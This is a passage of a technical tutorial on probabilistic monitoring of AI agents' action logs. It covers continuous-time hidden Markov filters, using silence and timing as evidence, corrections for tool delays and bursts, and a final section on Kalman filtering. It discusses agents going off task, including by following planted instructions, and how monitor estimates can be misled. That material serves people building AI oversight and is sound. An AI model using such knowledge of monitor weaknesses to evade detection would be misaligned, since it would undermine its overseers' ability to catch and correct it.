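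The last column comes from a discrete model that runs in sample time, treating every gap as five minutes, the average for an on-task agent. A different step length would change the 22%, but the model would still give the same answer for all three gaps. The error can also go the other way. If the belief is 90% and the next action is unflagged, the continuous-time filter gives 85% when that action comes five minutes later and 20% when it comes six hours later. The discrete model gives 85% both times, so its estimate stays too high after the long gap. During a burst, it discounts earlier evidence too quickly. If the agent takes 70 actions in ten minutes, the model applies almost six hours of drift.

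### Filtering and smoothing

A filter uses only the observations up to the present moment. Smoothing revises the belief about an earlier moment using the observations that came after it. The forward-backward algorithm does this by running the forward recursion, then working backward from the end of the log to compute how probable the later observations are given each possible state at each moment. For each moment, multiplying the two results state by state and rescaling them to sum to one gives the smoothed belief.

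The flag that arrived an hour after the person's check left the filter's belief that the agent was off task at 50%. If another flag arrives five minutes later, the smoothed belief that the agent was off task at the time of the first flag rises to 90%. If an unflagged action arrives instead, that belief falls only to 45%, because most actions by off-task agents are also unflagged. The first flag also raises the belief that the agent was off task at the time of the check from 2% to 8%.

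A live alarm has to use the filter, because the later entries don't exist yet. Smoothing suits an investigator who wants to know when the agent strayed. Reporting the accuracy of smoothed beliefs as a live monitor's accuracy makes the monitor look better than it is.

An investigator may also want a single most likely history. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely sequence of states at the observation times, but Liu and colleagues explain why extending that history to the exact switch times is a problem. When the states at both ends of a gap are known, the agent spends nearly all the time in the state it leaves most slowly under the most likely trajectory, if one exists. They instead look for the most likely order of states, summing over all possible durations, and then compute the expected time in each state separately.

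### Learning the rates when nobody sees the switches

If someone could watch the agent's state continuously, they could calculate each rate by dividing the number of departures from a state by the hours spent in it. For example, 30 departures in 300 hours on task give a rate of 0.1 per hour. A log shows neither number. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Learning of Continuous-Time Hidden Markov Models for Disease Progression*, estimate both with expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that alternates between estimating the missing quantities and refitting the model.

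EM starts from a guess at Q. Smoothing with that guess gives, for every gap, the probability of each pair of states at its two ends. The next step is to work out what probably happened inside the gap. Write P(x) for exp(Qx) and q_ij for the rate from i to j. If the agent is in state k at the start of a gap of length t and in state l at the end, the expected number of switches from i to j in between is

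(q_ij / P_kl(t)) ∫ P_ki(x) P_jl(t − x) dx, with x running from 0 to t.

The integrand covers the agent's path from k to i in time x and, after the switch from i to j, from j to l in the remaining time. The integral sums over every time at which the switch could have happened. A similar formula gives the expected time in each state. In the two-state example, an agent that is on task at both ends of a six-hour gap on average leaves and returns 0.36 times during the gap and spends about half an hour off task.

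EM weights these expectations by the probabilities of the end states and sums them over the log. Each new rate is the expected number of switches divided by the expected time in the state they start from. EM then repeats these steps with the new Q until the likelihood stops rising. It can stop at a local maximum, so designers usually run it from several starting guesses.

Replacing the smoothed probabilities with the single most likely states can make the estimated rates much less accurate. Liu and colleagues compared this shortcut with full EM on simulated data with five states and 100,000 observations, where each state produced readings scattered around its own number. When the standard deviation was half the distance between neighbouring states, the average relative error in the rates was 4% for full EM and 48% for the shortcut. When it was twice that distance, the errors were 51% and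 93%. A designer who labels every log entry with its most likely state and then counts how often the label changes runs the same risk, because single actions are usually weak evidence and many of those changes would be noise. Full EM's 51% error also shows that even a very long log may not determine the rates when the emissions overlap heavily.

Computing the integrals once limited the method to small models. In 2015, Liu and colleagues advised against the fastest approach, which breaks Q down into eigenvalues and eigenvectors, because it failed at least once at every noise level in their simulation. By 2021, Liu and colleagues recommended a faster version of it because adding random noise to the initial guess at Q avoided most failures. They fitted a model with 105 states to records from 101 eyes with glaucoma. It predicted a later visual field index with an average error of 4.6, compared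 with 5.6 for a Bayesian regression and 7.0 for ordinary linear regression. The method can therefore handle real, irregular records of modest size, but glaucoma only gets worse, which makes it easier to track than a condition that comes and goes.

### Transition matrices that match no generator, or several

Some designers will start from a transition matrix for a fixed interval, perhaps because a reviewer noted the agent's state once an hour. To use it with irregular gaps, they need a generator Q such that exp(Q) equals that matrix. Finding such a Q is called the embedding problem, and a matrix that has one is called embeddable. *Recombination in discrete and continuous time from the viewpoint of Markov embedding* (2026) points out that an embeddable matrix also has an n-th root for every n, namely exp(Q/n). An embeddable hourly matrix therefore has half-hourly and minute-by-minute versions,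 both with valid probabilities.

Baake and Sumner (2023), in *Embedding of Markov matrices for d ⩽ 4*, restate a theorem by Kendall that settles the case of two states. Let a be the probability of switching from the first state to the second over one interval, and b the probability of switching back. The matrix is embeddable exactly when a + b is less than 1. There is then only one generator, and its two rates are a and b multiplied by

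−ln(1 − a − b) / (a + b).

For the one-hour matrix of the two-state example, a is 0.0787 and b is 0.3148. The multiplier is 1.27, which gives the original rates of 0.1 and 0.4.

The condition fails for an agent that tends to alternate. Suppose that at each step a searching agent starts editing with probability 0.7, and an editing agent goes back to searching with probability 0.6. An agent that is searching now is less likely than average to be searching at the next step, and more likely than average at the one after. No pair of constant rates can produce this pattern in continuous time, because the probability of searching would approach its average without crossing it. Baake and Sumner consider a discrete model questionable if it can't be embedded and the process runs in continuous time. But an agent changes its phase of work by taking a step, so sample time may be the better choice for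 this state.

Sampling error can also make an estimated matrix non-embeddable even when the true matrix is embeddable, as Aurouet and Patilea (2025) warn in *Discrete-time Markov chains with random observation times*. This happens easily with long intervals. In the two-state example, a + b is 0.95 over six hours. If a reviewer records 100 six-hour transitions from each state, the estimate of a + b has about a one in five chance of reaching 1 or more, which leaves no generator. Aurouet and Patilea study things like banknotes, whose location people record directly but at irregular times. They take the logarithm of the estimated matrix and, if the result isn't a valid generator, adjust it until it is.

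With three or more states, several generators can produce the same transition matrix. For example, one agent might cycle from searching to editing to executing and back to searching, leaving each phase at a rate of 2π/√3 (about 3.63) per hour, while another goes through the same cycle in reverse at the same rate. Their one-hour matrices are identical, with a 33.0% chance of being in the same phase an hour later and a 33.5% chance of being in each of the others, so hourly snapshots can't distinguish the two agents, however many there are. Half-hourly snapshots can, because the first agent has a 37% chance of being one phase further on and a 30% chance of being one phase back, and these figures are swapped for the second. Uneven gaps therefore help, because two generators that produce the same matrix at one interval usually produce different matrices at others.

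Software usually looks for a generator by computing the principal logarithm, the standard choice when a matrix has several logarithms. *An open set of 4×4 embeddable matrices* (2020) proves that with four states this method can miss a generator that exists. The matrices where this happens form an open set, so small enough changes in the probabilities don't remove the problem.

Fitting Q directly by EM always gives a valid generator, because each rate is an expected count divided by an expected time. But if two generators fit the log equally well, the one EM returns depends on the starting guess.

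### Where the emission probabilities come from

Labelled runs are the most reliable source of emission probabilities. If testers know that an agent was off task for 500 actions and the rule flagged 100 of them, the estimated probability of a flag when the agent is off task is 20%. Without labels, expectation-maximization (EM) can estimate the emission probabilities along with the transition rates, but someone still has to find out what the fitted states mean.

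The recursion multiplies the emission probabilities as if each action were independent evidence, however the designer obtained them. Starting from the 20% base rate, three flags in quick succession raise the belief to 99.6%. This is far too confident if all three come from one script that reads the same password file three times. The designer can merge such repeats into one observation or let the emission probabilities depend on the previous action.

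Blackwell (2019), in *Integrated Continuous-time Hidden Markov Models*, identifies another assumption, the snapshot property, under which an observation depends only on the state at that instant. An animal's position violates it, because the position depends on everything the animal did since the last reading. Some log entries also violate it, such as the number of files changed since the last commit. If an agent was off task for most of the gap and returned just before the entry, the entry would still reflect the off-task work, and an ordinary filter would wrongly attribute that work to the present state. Blackwell samples possible switching times within each gap. Given those times, the model becomes an ordinary hidden Markov model again, and the forward recursion works. The sampling takes far more computation than a single matrix exponential per gap.

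Much of an action log is text, and nobody can write down the probability of a particular shell command for an off-task agent. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes asking a large language model. The model reads the latest evidence and returns a probability q(s) for each state, and the filter uses those numbers in place of the emission probabilities:

b(s) = b̃(s) q(s)^η / Σ b̃(r) q(r)^η, summed over all states r.

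The exponent η, between 0 and 1, controls how much the language model's output affects the belief. At 0 the filter ignores the language model, and at 1 it uses the model's probabilities without discounting them. Suppose the predicted belief that the agent is off task is 9.1%, as it was after the one-hour gap, and the language model assigns a 90% probability to off task. The belief rises to 47% with η = 1 and to 23% with η = 0.5. Dixon proves that the formula gives the unique belief that optimises a particular trade-off between staying close to the prediction and agreeing with the language model, with η as the weight on agreement.

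The formula uses the probability of the state given the evidence in place of the probability of the evidence given the state. The two are proportional only if the language model's prior gives every state the same probability. If that prior puts agents off task a fifth of the time, the model may output 20% for an action that carries no information. With η = 1, the filter would then lower a 20% probability of being off task to 6%, and would lower it again at the next uninformative action. Dividing q(s) by the language model's prior would correct this, but that prior may be unknown. Having the language model reread the whole log at every step causes a similar problem, because it counts old evidence again each time. Tempering reduces both errors but doesn't remove them.

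Dixon acknowledges that the language model may be badly calibrated, overconfident or sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and recommends checking its probabilities against outcomes. The paper tests the filter on daily share prices from 2021 to 2025 rather than on agent logs, with four market regimes and one step per trading day. The test shows that the filter turns the language model's answers into smooth and plausible regimes, but the results include no calibration score.

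A designer can use the same judgement more safely by treating the language model's answer as another observation and counting how often it occurs in labelled runs. If the model outputs "over 80% off task" for 3% of on-task actions and 30% of off-task actions, that answer multiplies the odds that the agent is off task by ten, regardless of the 80% figure. The designer needs new counts from labelled runs whenever the prompt or the model changes.

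### Why the chain must allow a return

A zero in Q rules out a direct switch between two states. *A probabilistic disease progression modeling approach* explains that modellers use zeros to restrict how a disease can develop, whereas a Q without zeros lets patients recover as well as get worse. The glaucoma model allows only forward moves. Using that structure for an agent would make "off task" permanent. In the two-state example with a return rate of zero and no new observations, a 2% belief that the agent is off task rises to 46% after six hours and 91% after a day. With the original return rate, it never rises above 20%.

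Agents do sometimes recover from errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate desktop programs and websites. In a typical error, the agent typed the name of a departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the search form. Two language models proposed labels for when each error began and whether the agent recovered without help, and three researchers checked every label. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors, with a recovery rate of 54.8% in a set of mostly desktop tasks and 32.8% in a set of web tasks. These rates are lower bounds on the share of errors that would eventually end, because some of the remaining errors might have ended if the run had continued.

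In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised its mistake. For example, it might go back and forth between two product pages for a while and then buy the right product. A monitor that waited for an apology or an explicit correction would miss these recoveries, about a quarter of the total. A filter doesn't need either signal, because ordinary on-task actions gradually lower its estimated probability that the agent is off task.

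Most of these errors are slips by an agent that is still trying to do what the user asked, which is different from being off task. An agent following a stranger's planted instruction may have no reason to notice anything wrong, so its return rate could be much lower. The study also counts steps rather than minutes, so it can't provide an hourly rate. It supports a nonzero return rate for ordinary errors, but designers still have to estimate the rate for the condition they care about.

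The rate may also depend on the agent. On tasks where all three of the language models that Duan and colleagues tested made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of them, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. *Decomposing heterogeneity in disease progression speeds and pathways*, which models the nerve disease ALS, has a simple way to let individuals differ: it gives each patient a speed that multiplies all the rates in Q. In the two-state example, an agent with twice the speed would still be off task 20% of the time, but the belief about it would approach that base rate twice as fast. One speed per agent probably isn't enough for these three models, because they all had a median recovery time of two steps on shared tasks, so they differed in how often they recovered rather than how fast. It would be better to estimate a separate Q for each model, if there are enough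 labelled runs.

### When stays are not exponential

If the time spent in a mode is exponentially distributed, as the Markov property requires, the chance of leaving the mode soon doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. The recovery times that Duan and colleagues measured don't fit this. The median was two steps for the mostly desktop tasks, but the longest recovery took 78. If an error had the same chance of ending at every step, a median of two would require that chance to be at least 29%, and the probability of an error lasting 78 steps would be less than one in 100 billion. The data pool several kinds of error and three language models, so each kind might still have a constant chance of its own. Even then, for a monitor that can't tell the kinds apart, an error is less likely to end soon the longer it has lasted.

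The standard fix is to split the off-task state in two. Suppose 90% of departures from the task are short detours that last an hour on average, and 10% are long ones that last 16 hours on average. The overall average is still 2.5 hours, and the agent is off task 20% of the time, as before. The model now has three states, which are on task, short detour and long detour. The agent leaves the task for a short detour at a rate of 0.09 per hour and for a long one at 0.01 per hour. It returns from a short detour at a rate of 1 per hour and from a long one at 0.0625 per hour. Both detour states have the emission probabilities of the old off-task state, and the forward recursion works as before.

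The two-state model would overestimate how likely an agent is to stay on a new detour, and greatly overestimate how likely it is to return from a long one. An agent that has just left its task has a 43% chance of still being on the same detour an hour later, compared with 67% in the two-state model. After eight continuous hours off task, its chance of returning within the next hour is 6%, compared with 33% in the two-state model.

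The length of a stay in a mode can also vary less than an exponential distribution implies. An agent that follows a planted instruction might need about 20 minutes to carry it out and will rarely finish in one minute. A designer can represent this by splitting the mode into several stages that the agent passes through in order. With four equal stages, the standard deviation of the stay is half its average, while for an exponential stay the two are equal.

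A semi-Markov model lets the designer choose any distribution for how long the agent stays in each state. The Markov property then holds only at the moments when the agent switches. Between switches, the chance of switching depends on how long the agent has been in its current state, so the filter must track a joint belief about the state and the time since the agent entered it. The matrix exp(QΔ) no longer gives the transition probabilities over a gap of length Δ, so the designer has to solve integral equations numerically or divide the possible durations into bins. With 100 bins, the belief in the two-state example would have 200 entries instead of two.

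A few extra states are usually better to try first, but they need a lot of data. Short and long detours produce the same kinds of actions, so only their length distinguishes them. If one detour in ten is long, a log with 50 detours contains about five long ones from which to estimate a rate.

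## Silence and timing as evidence

The forward recursion uses the length of a gap only to work out how far the belief has drifted. But in the two-state example, an on-task agent acts every 5 minutes on average and an off-task agent every 15, so 15 minutes without an action is evidence that the agent is off task. To use that evidence, the monitor needs a model that also treats the times of the actions as random.

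### The likelihood of a log

A marked point process is a random sequence of event times in which each event carries a label, here the kind of action. Its basic quantity is the conditional intensity λ*(t), the rate of events at time t given everything that has happened so far, such as 12 per hour. More precisely, it is the probability, given that history, of an event in the next short interval, divided by the interval's length, in the limit as the interval shrinks to zero. The asterisk means that the rate can depend on the history. Multiplying λ*(t) by f*(k | t), the probability that an event at time t is of kind k, gives the intensity of that kind of action.

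For a log with actions of kinds k₁, k₂, … at times t₁, t₂, …, the log-likelihood is

log L = Σ log λ*(tᵢ) + Σ log f*(kᵢ | tᵢ) − ∫ λ*(u) du,

where the integral covers the whole period of observation. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns*, train their model on this formula without the term for labels. The integral accounts for the periods without events. A model with a high intensity during a quiet hour gets a low likelihood, because it predicted actions that didn't come.

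Suppose an agent logs actions at a constant rate of 12 per hour when on task and 4 per hour when off task, and stays in one state for an hour. If it logs three actions, the log-likelihood, leaving out the labels, is 3 ln 12 − 12 = −4.5 if it is on task and 3 ln 4 − 4 = 0.2 if it is off task. The log is therefore about 110 times as likely from an off-task agent. If it logs twelve actions instead, the log is about 180 times as likely from an on-task agent. Because the rates are constant, only the number of actions affects these likelihoods, not when in the hour they happened.

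### The Markov-modulated Poisson filter

A Poisson process produces events at random moments at a known rate. In a Markov-modulated Poisson process, the rate depends on a hidden state that switches according to a generator. The two-state example is a Markov-modulated Poisson process with marks.

To derive its filter, cut a silent period into slices of length d, measured in hours. Let p be the belief that the agent is off task. Within a slice, switching changes p by 0.1(1 − p)d − 0.4pd, as it did when the filter ignored timing. The monitor then observes that no action came, which has probability 1 − 4d if the agent is off task and 1 − 12d if it is on task. By Bayes' rule, the belief becomes

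p(1 − 4d) / [p(1 − 4d) + (1 − p)(1 − 12d)],

which for small d is approximately p + (12 − 4)p(1 − p)d. Adding the two changes and letting d shrink to zero gives the equation for silence:

dp/dt = 0.1(1 − p) − 0.4p + (12 − 4)p(1 − p).

The last term is the evidence from silence. It is largest when the monitor's estimate is most uncertain, and it would be zero if the two action rates were equal.

When an action arrives, the belief jumps. The odds that the agent is off task are multiplied by the ratio of the action rates and the ratio of the mark probabilities. For a flagged action, that is (4/12) × (0.20/0.02), or 3.3. For an unflagged action, it is (4/12) × (0.80/0.98), or 0.27. The flag alone would multiply the odds by ten, but the increase is smaller because an action is three times as likely at a given moment if the agent is on task.

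Bayraktar and Ludkovski (2007), in *Sequential Tracking of a Hidden Markov Chain Using Point Process Observations*, give the filter for any finite number of states. If Λ is the diagonal matrix of action rates, the belief after a silence of length t is b exp((Q − Λ)t), rescaled to sum to one. This is the earlier prediction step with Q − Λ in place of Q. Before rescaling, the entries sum to the probability that the silence lasts at least t.

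The table starts from the belief of 2% that follows a person's check on the agent.

| Silence since the check | Belief, timing ignored | Belief, silence counted | Then an unflagged action | Then a flagged action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.7% | 4.8% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 15 minutes | 4.1% | 18% | 5.5% | 42% |
| 30 minutes | 6.0% | 59% | 28% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 9.1% | 94% | 81% | 98% |

After 15 minutes of silence, the belief is 18%, compared with 4% for a filter that ignores timing. After an hour of silence, it is 81% even if the agent then takes an ordinary action. If the silence continued, the belief would level off at 95%, because there is always some chance that the agent has just returned to its task and hasn't acted yet.

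Timing can also lower the belief that the agent is off-task. With an unflagged action every five minutes, that belief settles near 0.7%, compared with about 3.2% in the filter that ignored timing. In some settings, silence itself is reassuring. Bayraktar and Ludkovski describe a security monitor that receives radar alarms or reports of camera movement, which arrive more often during a breach, so silence is evidence against one. Similarly, if off-task agents turned out to act faster than on-task ones, the last term in the equation would change sign.

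An investigator can use the same evidence to reconstruct an agent's past. *Fast MCMC Sampling for Markov Jump Processes and Extensions* (Rao and Teh, 2012) gives a method for sampling complete histories of the hidden state, including the exact switching times, from their distribution given the events. The method scatters candidate switching times at random over the log, at a rate at least as high as the fastest rate of leaving any state. An ordinary discrete forward-backward pass then samples a state at each candidate. The method discards the candidates at which nothing switched, scatters fresh ones, and repeats the cycle. With 0.8 candidates per hour, a week of the two-state example has about 134 candidates on average, whereas a one-minute grid has 10,080 points. Unlike a fixed grid, the random grid introduces no approximation error.

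### When timing is ignorable

Many monitors leave timing out of the calculation, which is sometimes justified. In *Likelihood inference for incompletely observed stochastic processes*, Commenges and Gégout-Petit work out when this is safe in continuous time. They describe the observation scheme as a second random process that equals 1 when the hidden process is being observed and 0 otherwise. The scheme is ignorable if the correct likelihood equals the likelihood that treats the observation times as fixed in advance, apart from a factor that doesn't involve the parameters of interest.

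Commenges and Gégout-Petit's main condition is that, at every moment, the intensity of the next observation given everything observed so far stays the same if one also learns the whole path of the hidden process. They prove that this condition implies ignorability. The theorem assumes that, given the hidden path, the parameters of interest have no further influence on the observation times. It also assumes that the possible sets of observation times can be listed, which holds in practice because clocks round. The result extends to noisy observations, such as actions that give only partial evidence of a state. They stress that the condition must hold for the real process that generates the observation times, so a designer can't satisfy it just by leaving the times' dependence on the hidden process out of the model.

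The theorem is about estimating parameters, but a similar argument applies to a belief about the hidden state. If the intensity of the next observation is the same in every hidden state, it multiplies each state's probability by the same number, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 cancels that number.

A corollary is that timing is ignorable when the schedule can be worked out from past observations. Commenges and Gégout-Petit give the example of a clinic that schedules visits for patients with HIV by their CD4 count, a measure of immune cells. The next visit is in three months if the count is at least 500, two months if it is between 200 and 500, and one month if it is lower. Sicker patients come more often, but the timing is ignorable because the count that determined the next visit is already in the data. The condition fails if doctors also bring visits forward because of symptoms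 that the model leaves out.

A monitor that polls an agent works like the clinic. For example, it might take a snapshot of the agent's current activity every ten minutes, but switch to every minute for a while after a suspicious snapshot. The timing is ignorable because it depends only on earlier snapshots. But if an operator orders an extra snapshot because a colleague has complained about the agent, and the complaint isn't in the data, the timing of that snapshot is evidence about the agent's state.

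If a monitor instead hears from the agent only when it acts, the condition holds in the two-state example only if the two rates are equal. The intensity of the next observation is 12(1 − p) + 4p for someone who knows only the log, which is 10.4 when p is 20%, and either 12 or 4 for someone who also knows the state. Rao and Teh draw the same distinction when they say that observation times that depend on the hidden state result in "continuous-time" observations, since such a monitor is observing even when nothing arrives.

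A monitor that polls can still use silence as evidence if each poll also returns the number of actions since the last one, which can be treated as an ordinary observation. If the agent doesn't switch states between polls, the probability of zero actions in 15 minutes is e⁻¹ ≈ 37% when it is off-task and e⁻³ ≈ 5% when it is on-task. An event-driven monitor would get the same evidence from 15 minutes of silence.

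### When the delay comes from the environment

An hour of silence has a probability of 1.8% if the agent stays off task and about 6 in a million if it stays on task. Neither state explains the silence well. The filter still gives a 94% probability that the agent is off task, because it includes no other explanation and being off task explains the silence far better than being on task.

Silence in real logs has many other explanations, such as slow tools, queues and approvals that take hours. Suppose that one action in a hundred, in either state, is followed by a wait of more than an hour for someone's approval. An hour of silence then has a probability of about 1.0% on task and 2.8% off task, ignoring switches during the hour. This makes the silence 2.8 times as likely from an off-task agent, compared with almost 3,000 times without the approvals, and raises a 2% belief that the agent is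 off task to only about 5%. Long silences are so rare in the original model that ordinary delays account for most of them, so a delay that affects only 1% of actions removes nearly all the evidence.

The timing of events in business records can depend strongly on the procedure being followed. *Foundation Models for Event Prediction Across Heterogeneous Event Logs* (Spaeh, Jaffe and colleagues, 2026) notes that steps in a loan application may follow each other within seconds or minutes, while later approval stages may take days. A monitor that took slow periods to mean the clerk was distracted would mostly detect applications awaiting approval.

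The best remedy is to separate waiting from acting by logging each tool call when the agent makes it and each result when it comes back. The monitor then knows when the agent is blocked waiting for a result. A blocked agent can't act in either state, so both action rates are zero and the silence term disappears. *Explicit computations for some Markov modulated counting processes* (2016) gives a similar example from credit risk. Its filter follows a fixed number of parties, each of which can default once. After the last default, no further event is possible, and the belief changes only through the switching rates.

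In the two-state example, a 15-minute silence that falls entirely within an open tool call raises the 2% belief to 4%, rather than 18%. If the tool returns after 12 minutes and the agent then does nothing for 3 minutes, the belief rises to 6%. The designer could also rule out switching during the call, on the grounds that a language model can't change state while it isn't running. The belief would then stay at 2% until the result comes back. The result may contain a planted instruction, so the designer should allow for a switch at that moment.

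Some software for supervising agents already keeps the necessary records. The supervisor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules. Its event history records calls and returns separately, and the rules cannot use a call's result until the tool returns. But the rules count positions in the sequence of actions. A return adds no position, and "next" means the next action, however long it takes. The designer of a point-process filter would have to use the timestamps in the event history.

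If the log doesn't record when tool calls return, the designer can condition on the tool by estimating a separate distribution of the time to the next action for each kind of tool, in both on-task and off-task runs. If a test suite takes 20 minutes whether or not the agent is on-task, the two distributions after "run tests" are nearly the same, and a 15-minute gap barely changes the belief about the agent's state. The same gap after a file read would still be strong evidence. The model keeps the choice of tool as a mark, so running suspiciously many test suites still counts as evidence.

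Queueing at a busy model provider is harder to separate from thinking, because both delay the agent between one result and the next call. Other agents that use the same provider can serve as a control. If they all slow down at once, the cause is almost certainly outside the agent, and the designer can scale both action rates down by the same factor for that period.

After any of these corrections, the designer has to estimate the action rates again. Figures such as 12 and 4 per hour are averages over all time, including the waits. The rates per hour of unblocked time will be higher, and they may be much closer together, for example if off-task agents acted less often only because they used slower tools. The labelled runs also need the same delays as real use. If testers approve every request automatically in the off-task runs, but the on-task runs come from ordinary work with human approvals,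 a filter fitted to those runs will count fast action as evidence that an agent is off task.

### Bursts and self-excitation

Even without outside delays, agents don't act at a steady rate. Statisticians often model bursts with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In its simplest form, the intensity is

λ*(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ)), summed over all earlier events.

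Here μ is the baseline rate, α is the jump in the rate at each event, and β is the speed at which the jump fades. On average, each event directly triggers α/β further events. If α/β is below one, the long-run rate is μ / (1 − α/β). *Hyper Hawkes Processes* (2025) points out that an analyst can trace each event's contribution to the later rate. In an agent's log, this would show how much of the current rate comes from a burst two minutes ago and how much from the baseline.

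Silence can be weaker evidence that an agent is off task when its actions come in bursts. Suppose an on-task agent has a baseline of 2.4 actions per hour, and each action triggers 0.8 others on average, with the effect fading with a time constant of one minute. This agent averages 12 actions per hour. An off-task agent with a baseline of 0.8 and the same triggering averages 4. If no earlier burst is still fading, the probability that an action is followed by at least 15 minutes of silence is e^(−1.4), or 25%, on task and e^(−1), or 37%, off task. With steady rates and the same averages, the probabilities would be 5% and 37%. The silence is therefore only 1.5 times as likely from the off-task agent, compared with 7.4 times under steady rates. A monitor that assumes steady rates would treat the pauses between bursts as stronger evidence of off-task behavior than they are.

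The filter can handle this easily as long as each state's intensity depends only on that state and on the recorded events, because the monitor can then calculate both intensities at every moment. The difference between them replaces the constant 12 − 4 in the equation for silence, and their ratio replaces 4/12 at each action.

The log may give all the tool calls of one step the same timestamp, and these ties need separate treatment. Under steady rates, each call divides the odds that the agent is off task by three, before its mark is considered. Eight parallel calls would therefore divide the odds by more than 6,500, even though the model made only one decision. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Business Process Executions with Neural Temporal Point Processes* (Yuan, Grigori and van der Aa, 2026) describes the same problem in business records, where up to 46% of consecutive events had identical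 timestamps. The standard neural Hawkes model that they started from gives such ties a probability of zero. They added a separate probability for a gap of zero and described positive gaps with a mixture of distributions, so that one part can cover fast automated handoffs and another slow human steps. For an agent's log, it may be simpler to treat each step as one event whose mark lists all its calls.

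### Point-process studies from 2026

Liu and colleagues looked for accounts that took part in state-backed influence campaigns on social networks. Their data cover five campaigns, with 7,466 campaign accounts and 59,574 ordinary ones. They trained a neural version of the Hawkes process, without labels, on the posting times of all accounts and ranked the accounts by how improbable their timing was. They also used a language model to assess each account from its posts and their times, then combined both results into a final score.

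The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged accounts that are campaign accounts, averaged over thresholds. Random scores would give an area about equal to the share of campaign accounts in the data.

| Campaign | Random | Language model only | Timing only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| China | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
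| Iran | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Russia | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Timing was much more informative than the language model's judgement. Adding the text to the point process didn't help, with an average of 0.64. But part of the timing signal may come from how the data were collected. The source had complete timelines for campaign accounts, but for ordinary accounts it had at most the last 100 posts from days when they took part in the same discussions. Liu and colleagues capped campaign accounts at 100 posts a day to reduce the mismatch, but these accounts still average about 410 posts each, compared with about 65 for ordinary accounts. The method also scores a whole account after the fact and doesn't track a state that changes while the account is active.

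The business studies test whether point processes predict the next event well, which is a weaker test than whether they recover a hidden state. Yuan and colleagues used ten public logs, including records of hospital sepsis treatment and travel reimbursements. Averaged over the logs, a classical Hawkes process with marks predicted the next activity correctly 49% of the time, compared with 67% for their neural model. The Hawkes process also predicted the time of the next event less accurately on nine of the ten logs. On the sepsis log, its average error was 0.46 days, compared with 0.26 days for the neural model.

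Yuan and colleagues also checked calibration, which matters more to a monitor because it acts on probabilities. Their model's intervals for the remaining time of a case had the smallest gap between nominal and actual coverage, or tied for it, on six logs. But the intervals were never the narrowest, and on one log they averaged 3,277 days wide, while the cases averaged 96 days. The model was also given the number of events remaining in each case, which its competitors weren't given and a monitor of a running agent wouldn't know.

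Spaeh and colleagues compared methods on 50 datasets, which they split into easy, moderate and hard. On the moderate ones, a neural Hawkes model predicted the type of the next event about as well as a GRU, a standard recurrent neural network (65% against 66%). It was worse at predicting the time, with an average error of 0.76 times the mean gap, against 0.54 for the GRU. Two other neural point processes had errors of more than 10,000 times the mean gap in every group, so Spaeh and colleagues excluded them. Evidently, a model built around event times can still predict them badly when gaps range from seconds to days.

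None of this work used the action logs of AI agents, and a search of the literature found no study that applies a Markov-modulated Poisson filter or a Hawkes model to such logs to infer a hidden state. Studies that combine Hawkes processes with language models usually use the process to generate event times. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* uses one to set when simulated email users become active, with a daily rhythm in the baseline and a decay rate based on the median gap in real email. In *HawkesLLM* (2026), a fitted Hawkes process determines when each new message is sent and which network node sends it, and a language model writes the text. The Moltbook study comes closer because it classed agents by the regularity of their gaps, but it used a simple ratio rather than a point-process model.

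The filter's mathematics is therefore proven, but its usefulness for AI agents is an extrapolation. Testing that usefulness would require labelled runs in which the agent goes off task at a known moment, with separate timestamps for calls and returns. The natural comparison is a second filter with the same states and marks but a single action rate for both states. If the first filter predicts the labels no better than the second on new runs, timing adds nothing to the predictions.

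## Tracking a quantity that varies by degree

Some hidden conditions vary by degree rather than switching between states such as on task and off task. An agent's reliability can slip from 95% to 90% over an afternoon, and its behaviour can depart slightly or severely from its usual pattern. The hidden state is then a number, and the monitor's belief about it is a probability density, a curve over all the values the number could have. A computer can't store an arbitrary curve exactly. The Kalman filter avoids this problem by assuming that the curve is always a Gaussian, or bell curve, so it only has to store a mean and a variance.

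### A number that returns to its usual level

The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is the usual model for a number that fluctuates around a typical level:

dX = θ(μ − X) dt + σ dW.

Here μ is the typical level, θ is the rate at which X returns to it, σ is the strength of the random fluctuations, and W is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) uses this model for the frequency of mains electricity, which fluctuates while grid operators keep bringing it back to its nominal value.

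Suppose that the belief at the start of a gap of Δ hours has mean m and variance P. The formula that Mews and colleagues give for the process over a gap leads to this prediction step:

predicted mean: m̃ = μ + (m − μ) e^(−θΔ)

predicted variance: P̃ = P e^(−2θΔ) + V(1 − e^(−2θΔ))

V is the stationary variance, σ²/(2θ). After a very long gap, the monitor's prediction for X has a mean close to μ and a variance close to V. With a reversion rate of 0.5 per hour, the predicted mean returns to μ as fast as the belief in the two-state example returns to its base rate.

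### The Kalman update

The filter also needs readings that equal X plus independent Gaussian noise with a known variance R. A reading could be a score for how unusual the agent's latest work looks. When a reading y arrives, the filter computes

gain: K = P̃ / (P̃ + R)

new mean: m = m̃ + K(y − m̃)

new variance: P = (1 − K) P̃

As *Learning with Confidence* (2025) explains, the gain determines how far to trust the sensor. At 0 the reading has no effect on the filter's estimate, and at 1 it replaces the estimate. Engineers call this version of the filter continuous-discrete because the state changes continuously while the readings come at separate moments.

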